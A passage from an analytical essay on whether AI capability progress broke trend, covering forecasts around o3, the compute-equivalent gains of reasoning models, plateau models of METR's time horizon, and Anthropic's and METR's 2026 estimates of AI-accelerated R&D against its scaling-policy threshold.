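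These scores were real evidence of a change, but they exaggerate its size. ARC-AGI-1 scores rose 5 points in the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and at that pace o3's gain would have taken more than fifty years. That figure is so large mostly because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped path, rising slowly at first and then quickly. OpenAI had also trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's public practice puzzles. The FrontierMath figure is an estimate by Binksmith and colleagues of what o3 would score at a limited cost. OpenAI had commissioned that benchmark and had access to all but 50 of its problems and solutions.

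The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the one ARC Prize had tested. The released version scored 147.1 on the ECI, 1.4 points above the trend line for reasoning models, or about five weeks of progress at their pace. If the December version had been equally capable, it would have been about five months ahead of that line when OpenAI announced it. On 31 December, outsiders could not tell whether o3 was an early look at an ordinary future product or an exceptional result that would be expensive to repeat.

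### How surprised were forecasters?

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers about AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. OpenAI happened to announce o3 while the survey was open, so we can compare what people expected before and after the announcement.

Binksmith and colleagues found that o3's score on FrontierMath had already exceeded the median forecast made before the announcement, even though that forecast was for a full year later. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. Forecasts on the other benchmarks generally rose as well.

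Epoch AI scored the survey's forecasts after 2025 ended. The last column below divides the actual gain by the gain the median forecaster expected, so a figure above 1 means progress was faster than forecast.

| Benchmark | Score before o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
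| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

Forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The largest error, on Cybench, was partly due to the survey, which gave the best existing score as 35% when US government testers had already measured 45% for o1. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on hacking tests.

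The pace of 2025 did not greatly surprise these forecasters. But the medians combine answers from before and after the o3 announcement, and the FrontierMath forecast was clearly accurate in large part because some respondents already knew about o3. The table is better evidence that forecasters could predict the next year after seeing the change than that they predicted the change itself.

The respondents were also unusual. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A more sceptical group would probably have been more surprised. Even these forecasters predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion.

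### A surprise, a jump or a change of slope?

Of the three definitions of a break, surprise gives the simplest answer. AI progress surprised informed people before 2025, and they knew it at the time. The clearest case is FrontierMath, where o3 exceeded the survey's forecast within weeks of the survey opening. But the surprise was about particular benchmarks, and the survey didn't measure whether people changed their minds about AI as a whole.

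AI Impacts' formula measures the size of a jump in years. On Epoch AI's current figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the record at 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-mini raised it to 136.6 twelve weeks later. At the non-reasoning models' pace of about 6.4 points a year, that 6.6-point gain would have taken just over a year. Subtracting the twelve weeks leaves a jump of about 0.8 years. If the earlier pace was 8.3 points a year, as in the analysis with connected lines, the jump is just under 0.6 years. Given the uncertainty in o1-mini's score alone, the jump could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.0 years.

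There was probably a jump before 2025, but it was worth at most slightly more than a year of progress at the earlier rate, and possibly well under a year. That is far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. Time-horizon measurements do not confirm the jump. In the original measurements, o1-preview reached 22 minutes, up from 19 for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At one doubling every seven months, that increase would have taken less than two months, but it took nearly three.

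Even an observer who had the ECI would have had trouble recognising the jump in September. Epoch AI calculated a range in which the next non-reasoning record should fall 90% of the time, and o1-mini was inside it. The first reasoning model clearly outside the range was o1, which OpenAI released in full on 17 December. It scored 142.7, against an upper limit of 139.2 for that date. The range also relies on models released up to February 2025, so an observer in December would have had less data.

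The slope probably also changed before 2025. The ECI frontier has risen nearly twice as fast since sometime in 2024, although the estimated date of the change is April if the fitted lines are connected and September if they are separate. The time horizon trend changed so late in 2024 that most of the faster growth came in 2025.

But this was the one kind of break that nobody could have established by 31 December 2024. Only two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, had set records on the ECI by then. A line through their scores rises by 23 points a year, far more than the 14 that reasoning models went on to sustain. A forecaster who treated both models as a one-off jump would have expected growth to return to 6 points a year. Only the models released in 2025 showed that both forecasts were wrong.

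## Was the change of 2024 due to software?

Reasoning models start out as ordinary language models. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions. The developer then turns it into a reasoning model by adding a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, mostly in maths and programming, with answers that a computer can check.

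The Chinese company DeepSeek published one such method, GRPO, in early 2024 and later used it to train its reasoning model R1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the method compares each attempt with the others:

signal = (reward for this attempt − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are correct. The signal is about +1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one, and training makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely. If all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the method works only once a model can solve some of the problems. Chains that check a step or try a second approach tend to succeed more often, so the model learns to write longer ones without anyone having to show it how to reason.

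Once trained, the model writes a chain like this before every answer. Each token takes a similar amount of computing power, so a chain 30 times as long takes roughly 30 times as much. As Epoch AI points out, over the same few months developers used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and each answer took more inference compute. Reinforcement learning changes the model, while the written reasoning lets it turn extra inference compute into better answers, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

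### The gain as a multiple of training compute

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their training compute, and found the amount of compute at which the curve reached o1's score. They divided that amount by GPT-4o's compute to get what they call the compute-equivalent gain, which was about 9 on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond.

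They repeated the calculation on two maths benchmarks and with other pairs of models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on, so extra training can explain very little of the gains.

The estimate rests on few models, and Ho and Berg had to guess which model each reasoning model came from. The GPT models also improved through better software as they grew, so the fitted curve attributes too much of their improvement to compute and understates the gain from reasoning. But using maths and science benchmarks overstates the gain, because reasoning helps most there. In Epoch AI's wider collection, scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks, though they rose by more than five percentage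 points on most of the others. Reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken.

The ECI gives a rough check on a wider set of tasks. With Ho and colleagues' average estimate of how capability rises with compute, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 as reference points for converting between scales, ten times the training compute is worth about 8.8 ECI points. Epoch AI's scores then imply these gains:

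| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Rise in ECI | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1-preview, 135.8 | 6.7 | 6-fold |
| GPT-4o (November 2024), 129.4 | o1, 142.7 | 13.3 | 33-fold |
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 | 6-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8 | 7.5 | 7-fold |

These figures are close to Ho and Berg's central estimate but no more precise. If they were calculated from the slopes of individual Llama families instead of the average slope, they would range from about 4-fold to 130-fold.

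### How much of it was extra computing power?

Developers have disclosed little about how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented case. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (roughly $1 million), or 20% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. At the rate used in the table, 20% more training compute should add 0.7 ECI points, but R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3.

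Other models used far less compute at this stage. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% as much as its base model's pre-training, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 0.01%. But both were first trained on reasoning written by other companies' models, so they don't show how much compute was needed to reach the frontier. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was enough for huge gains.

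Inference compute explains much more of the change. Ho and Berg tried to separate its effect from that of training with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. They attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributed a little over threefold, since the two multiply. However, even without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain they attributed to training also came from longer answers.

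Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, corrected for this in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (2025). He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different lengths of reasoning and used it to estimate what the model would score with as few tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet used.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
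|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This is good evidence that most of the first reasoning models' gains on these tests required far more inference compute. But it covers only one pair of models, and Ord had to assume that the newer model was built on the older one.

It also doesn't follow that inference compute would have produced the larger gains without the new training. Ord thinks reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of reasoning chains up to 30 times as long. Measuring the training's contribution would also require a test that Ord's comparison doesn't include, in which the older model gets 30 times as many tokens. If its MATH score hardly rose, nearly all of the 34-point gain would depend on the training, whereas a 20-point rise would mean that more inference compute alone could have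 produced most of the gain.

The mix may have changed after the first reasoning models. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute, a figure that almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage of training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. On a maths contest called AIME, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute. The same improvement would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

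Developers could make such increases because they began with so little reinforcement learning. Ord supposes, for illustration, that o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to the compute used in pre-training and o3's added 10%. The tenfold increase would then have raised total training compute by only 9%. Further increases raise the total much more once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, a level that xAI appeared to have reached with Grok 4 in July 2025.

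Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord's scaling estimate relies on a few points read from charts without full labels. In another study, a newer reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as fast as GRPO for the same proportional increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale. Later models also need fewer tokens for the same result. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but this is still strong evidence that progress in 2025 did not come only from longer answers.

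### Why does the trend bend before o1?

The best-fitting breakpoint in the ECI falls five months before o1-preview was released, which makes it harder to attribute the change to reasoning models. Even the end of the breakpoint's 90% range, 19 August, is more than three weeks before the release.

That range is less of a problem than it looks. Epoch AI obtained it by refitting the trend to resampled data, each time with two lines that had to meet. If the real change was a jump in September, such lines bend too early. Resampling shows how much the date depends on which models are in the data, but it can't correct for a curve of the wrong shape. The same kind of curve, fitted to the time horizon, bends in October 2024, shortly after the release of o1-preview.

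Still, something may have changed in the spring of 2024. On Epoch AI's current scores, Anthropic's best model rose from 126.5 in February to 134.3 in October, a rate of about 12 points a year, without long written reasoning. Google's models improved about as fast between May and December. OpenAI's ordinary models rose by only about 4 points a year, perhaps because the company was focusing on reasoning. So at two of the three leading companies, ordinary models improved nearly as fast in 2024 as the best reasoning models did later.

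Better post-training is a plausible cause. Ordinary training on human preferences is too old to explain the change, since OpenAI had released InstructGPT, which used it, by early 2022. But developers could have used reinforcement learning on checkable programming tasks before they trained models to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software for its time. Its October version had a time horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview and 9 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anthropic has not published enough about its training to confirm this explanation.

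Developers may also have cleaned up their training data and added more code. That could explain Claude's strength in programming, but it explains the whole bend less convincingly. If these data changes had caused the bend, METR's time horizon, which is measured largely on software tasks, should have changed early. Instead, it bends six months later than the broader ECI. This is only a modest objection because the dates are uncertain.

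METR's original measurements also suggest that the fast progress of ordinary models may have been a recovery from a slow period. The time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 30 minutes for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling every three and a half months. But GPT-4's November 2023 version had already reached 8.6 minutes. Between that record and the one set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, which matches the long-run pace.

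Most likely, ordinary models improved quickly in 2024 after a slow year, and reasoning models then added a jump and kept progress fast. We don't know how long ordinary models would have kept up their pace, because developers soon made nearly all their leading models reasoning models. Better post-training and data would also count as software, so the dispute about the date matters more for judging how much reasoning contributed than how much software did.

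### Two S-curves and a predicted plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Ge, Bastani and Bastani, gives reasoning a larger role. It treats the growth of METR's time horizon as the product of two technologies that each level off:

time horizon = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning. Each follows an S-curve over time, and r is zero for models without reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In an invented example, two such curves look like steady exponential growth for a long time.

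| Period | Base model | Multiplier from reasoning | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.3 | 16 |
| 6 | 7 | 4.6 | 32 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| 8 | 7 | 6.3 | 44 |

The horizon doubles in every period up to the sixth, although the base model has nearly stopped improving by the fifth. On this view, reasoning kept an old trend going when it would otherwise have slowed, and only another breakthrough can extend it further.

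When Ge and colleagues fitted the model to METR's data, the curve for base models was steepest on 21 November 2024, and the curve for reasoning was projected to be steepest on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off. The reasoning curve is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point, so if base models have stopped improving by then, the horizon would grow by less than a factor of two after June 2026.

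The data give little support for the split between the two curves. Of the 15 models in the analysis, the last one without reasoning is Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, a month before the estimated turning point for base models. After that, there are no direct measurements of base models, so the assumed S-shapes largely determine how much of the progress goes to each curve.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve, which was steepest in June 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 204 for the two-curve model and 340 for METR's exponential. But the errors are measured in minutes, so a small percentage error on a two-hour horizon counts for far more than a tenfold error on a horizon of a few seconds. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which treats those errors more evenly. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and present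 a plateau only as a plausible alternative.

The single S-curve soon failed. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. The record was around 100 minutes in June 2025, so the ceiling was roughly 200 minutes. METR measured 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, before the analysis appeared, but that measurement was very uncertain, with an interval from under two hours to about 20 hours. The next results were much further above the ceiling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice as long as for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was five hours, which is also above the ceiling.

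METR had changed its tasks by then, but that can't account for the difference. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on the enlarged suite. Doubling that every seven months would give about 11 hours in July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February. The record was 16 hours by May, according to Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is also far too small to explain the difference.

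The two-curve model is harder to test, because it predicts a slowdown only from the summer of 2026, when METR's suite was too easy to measure the best models well. On the ECI, no model beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 between 9 June and 13 August. Such a gap is not unusual, since o1 held the record for 15 weeks in early 2025, and the score was still inside the range that Epoch AI expected. In November, METR published results on much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau on tasks that a computer can check, though models still did worse than people on tasks that need judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments.

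The best opposing evidence is Naam's comparison of METR's trend with OpenAI's internal data. But it shows slower growth than forecast rather than a plateau, and Naam's figures concern messier work at a success rate of 80%.

Continued growth also doesn't refute the idea of overlapping S-curves, because Ge and colleagues allow for new breakthroughs. Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and to the programs that connect models with them. These could be a third curve. But if one can add a new curve whenever progress continues, the general theory is of little use for predicting when a plateau will come.

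### When is "software" the right word?

Software progress is usually defined with only training compute held fixed. By that definition, the first reasoning models were a large software advance, at least in maths and science, because their performance might otherwise have taken about ten times the training compute. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter defends this view by comparing reasoning training to the transformer, whose adoption also counts as algorithmic progress. The commenter concedes that reasoning models may differ from the transformer in simply using more inference compute in place of training compute.

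If inference compute is also held fixed, the advance is smaller. On MATH level 5, software would account for 6 of the 34 points in Ord's comparison. This stricter definition is useful for someone who pays for every answer, but it leaves out an important effect of reasoning models, which gave developers with spare compute more good ways to use it on a single hard problem. A method that makes extra compute more useful still counts as an invention, even if its benefits appear only when someone buys the compute.

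The faster growth after September 2024 is harder to classify. From o1 to o3, the ECI rose by 4.4 points. If total training compute rose by 9%, as in Ord's illustrative figures, compute should have added only about 0.3 points, and the other 4.1 would count as software progress under the standard method. But OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1 in the training stage that probably mattered most. A forecaster who counts that stage separately could reasonably call o1 a software breakthrough and attribute much of o3's improvement to more compute.

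## Can a break be recognised while it is happening?

At the end of 2024, observers had no published index to check for a break. By 2026 they had several, and Anthropic had begun testing its own trend for a break as it released new models. Its experience shows how much anyone can learn from the newest point on a trend.

### A slope ratio for each new model

The tests began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. The model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, introduced the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The AECI uses the same calculation as Epoch AI's index, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Few models have scores on both internal and public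 benchmarks, so readers can't compare AECI scores directly with public ECI scores.

To look for a break, Anthropic takes each of its models at its best setting, drops those that did not beat its previous record, fits two straight lines to the rest and calculates the slope ratio. Anthropic did not search for the best breakpoint. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and these two gave the lowest and highest ratios:

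| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio | Later models in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | Mythos Preview |

The higher ratio depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out 61 days apart, so if the start of the later line is fixed, a one-point error in that score changes the later slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by almost 0.4. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the later line is longer and also has to fit Opus 4.6, so the same error changes the ratio by only about 0.14.

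Mythos Preview's score was also unusually uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were large. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

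Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, made a simpler calculation. They read the scores off Anthropic's chart, getting about 145 for Opus 4.5, 152 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, and divided each gain by the time between releases. Their baseline was Anthropic's progress from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 16.4 points a year. Progress to Mythos Preview was 3.29 times the baseline measured from Opus 4.6 and 2.66 times measured from Opus 4.5. Anthropic's safety policy depends on whether progress has doubled, and two reasonable calculations that both start at Opus 4.5 give different answers, 1.86 and 2.66.

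Mythos Preview's distance from the old trend is a steadier measure than the slope ratio, which could mean anything from a modest speed-up to a fourfold one. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line through the company's earlier models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. With the earlier card's slope of 15.7 points a year, it would be a little over four months ahead.

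### What happened after Mythos Preview

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, showed that not every new Claude model would follow the steeper line. It scored 1.0 point above the old line, which is within the usual error and equivalent to less than a month of progress.

This doesn't show that Mythos Preview was a fluke. It reportedly belonged to a larger class of models than Opus, so Anthropic may have made a jump by training a bigger model while its smaller ones improved at the usual pace. Mythos Preview also appeared too late to have helped much in developing Opus 4.7.

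Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because Anthropic's method ignores models that don't set a record. After one exceptional model, the ratio stays high until another model beats that one, even if every release in between falls on the old trend. The rule makes sense for measuring the best a company can do, but it removes some of the earliest evidence that a jump was temporary.

Anthropic made one check that anyone watching for breaks should copy. It recalculated the index for each earlier release date, using only the scores available then. If many earlier models also looked like breaks when they were new, another apparent break would be weak evidence that the trend had changed.

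The public index gave a different result. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discusses outside estimates that put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's version of the index. Epoch AI's own data up to September 2026 also show no obvious bend in the line for reasoning models. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's internal benchmarks favour the skills it works on most.

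A company's trend can also bend when the industry's doesn't. OpenAI held the ECI record in early 2025, and Anthropic held it in the summer of 2026. A company that overtakes the leader has to improve faster than the frontier for a while, which looks like an acceleration on its own chart.

Industry totals can also suggest a break when no individual company's growth has sped up. Todd reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, total growth sped up even without either company growing faster than before.

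Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but concluded that AI had not doubled its rate of progress. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had worked without much help from AI. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

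Anthropic also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview could reflect only how much earlier models had helped to build it. Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear in its successors. An index of finished models therefore detects AI-driven acceleration at least one development cycle late, however good the statistics are.

### METR's evidence from inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined data that outsiders do not normally see: benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, forecasts for a future model and about 15 interviews. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

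METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani quote a plainer version in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

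Based on all the evidence, METR also judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This wider range reflects METR's uncertainty better than the confidence interval, which covers error in the benchmark trend but not whether the benchmarks measure the right thing. The interval is also somewhat too narrow if METR chose October 2025 because the curve seemed to bend there, as TasteVal's analysis of its own breakpoint showed.

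The baseline period began around the 2024 break, so METR was comparing Anthropic with a pace that was already fast for the industry. A doubling on top of that would be a second break. METR had thought this unlikely because it expected diminishing returns and the dependence on compute to prevent a marked acceleration unless some other input grew remarkably fast. Most of the project's staff changed their minds after seeing the internal data, though they still disagreed among themselves.

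### Why unreleased models mattered

Anthropic had already estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR attributes its higher figure to including newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three of these unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

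The move from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone with only the public models could still see a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

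We can see why by extending the old line of 13.6 points a year from October 2025 under two assumptions.

| Date | One-off jump of 5.8 points at Mythos Preview | Growth at 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5.8 points above the old line | about 6 points above |
| October 2026 | 5.8 points above | about 12 points above |

In April the two accounts predicted almost the same score, so no statistical test of Mythos Preview's result could have distinguished between them. By October their predictions differed by about 6 points, equivalent to more than five months of progress at the old rate. METR had models from those six months, which were not available to the public.

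Internal models give earlier warning, but anyone who adds them to a series has to date all the models the same way. Suppose a company dates its old models by their release and its newest by the end of training, and usually releases a model two months after training ends. Progress that took twelve months will seem to have taken ten, so the rate will look 20% too high. Anterola and colleagues recommend dating every model from when it became available inside the company, but companies don't always publish those dates.

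### Ruling out compute

Faster growth in training compute could also double a company's rate on the AECI, and outsiders can rarely check for it. METR had the internal figures, broken down by type of training, and was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration.

That doesn't mean that compute contributed nothing. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, it should have kept adding about as many points a year as before, and everything else must account for the increase. Ho and colleagues found that compute and software had contributed about equally to progress at the frontier. If the same was true of Anthropic, a doubling of the total rate with no change in the contribution from compute would mean that the software part had tripled:

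old rate: 0.5 from compute + 0.5 from software = 1

new rate: 0.5 from compute + 1.5 from software = 2

So this is much stronger evidence of a break in software progress than anything available for 2024, but the argument still has gaps. "Software" here means everything except training compute, including extra staff and the computing power spent on experiments. It would also include more inference compute if Anthropic let its newer models think for longer in the tests. Anthropic also redacted many of the details, so nobody outside the company can repeat the subtraction.

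### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR considered the estimate very uncertain. If the pace had doubled, other causes would have raised it from 1 to 1.2, and AI from 1.2 to 2. METR thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of how people developed Mythos Preview. AI's contribution seems to have grown later.

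Staff told METR that AI sped up research mostly by assisting people and seldom by working alone. In informal Slack polls in October, those with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, compared with about four times for Mythos Preview in April. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

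How much gains in personal productivity speed up the company's progress is especially uncertain. In April, Anthropic calculated that staff would need roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain they reported before overall progress doubled, because they also have to wait for computing power to test promising ideas. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75. The table extends both estimates to October's figure, assuming that each doubling of productivity speeds up progress by the same percentage.

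| Reported productivity gain | Speed-up on Anthropic's estimate | Speed-up on Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (April) | 1.3 times | 1.75 times |
| 12-fold (October) | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

METR's overall figure of about 2 falls between the two October values, so the polls are compatible with a doubling, as METR said. They would also have been compatible with many other results.

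### Reasons to doubt the estimate

METR listed several ways it might have overstated the acceleration. The AECI, like the public measures that sped up in 2024, consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work, including much research, may have sped up less.

Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The two system cards from April 2026 give different slopes for the trend up to Opus 4.6, 15.7 and 13.6 points a year. A later rate of 28.8 points a year is 1.8 times the first and 2.1 times the second, so a small revision to the old trend is enough to move the ratio across the threshold of 2.

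The estimate may also have been too low. Some growth rates inside the company had recently risen further, and AECI growth had sometimes understated the growth in a model's practical effects. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months, but its view of them had changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

Redaction is a more basic problem for everyone else. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. That judgement deserves some weight, since METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where it had relied on hidden evidence. But outside statisticians can't try another breakpoint or baseline, the choices that mattered most for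 Mythos Preview.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company had made them because the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and because publishing them might help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but a weaker one for withholding summary figures such as the growth of total training compute. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

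### When a safety policy depends on the slope

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters in practice for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. One way to meet it is to build a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, compared with the rate without significant help from AI. For the doubling to count, it must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of it, and that further progress would bring even greater acceleration.

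A doubling here means two years of ordinary progress made in one year. In the policy's example, which Anterola and colleagues quote, effective compute that normally grows ninefold a year would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

The threshold compares progress with AI to progress *without* it, which makes it harder to meet than METR's headline might suggest. On METR's central figures, Anthropic's rate was about 2 times the old one and would have been about 1.2 times the old one without AI, a ratio of only 1.7. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the observed rate would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one for AI to have doubled Anthropic's rate. METR considered a rate that high possible, so its evidence could not settle whether Anthropic had already met the threshold.

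People who had seen the evidence also disagreed. In July, Anthropic stated in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its public risk report in August again put the speed-up below a factor of 2. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 plausible.

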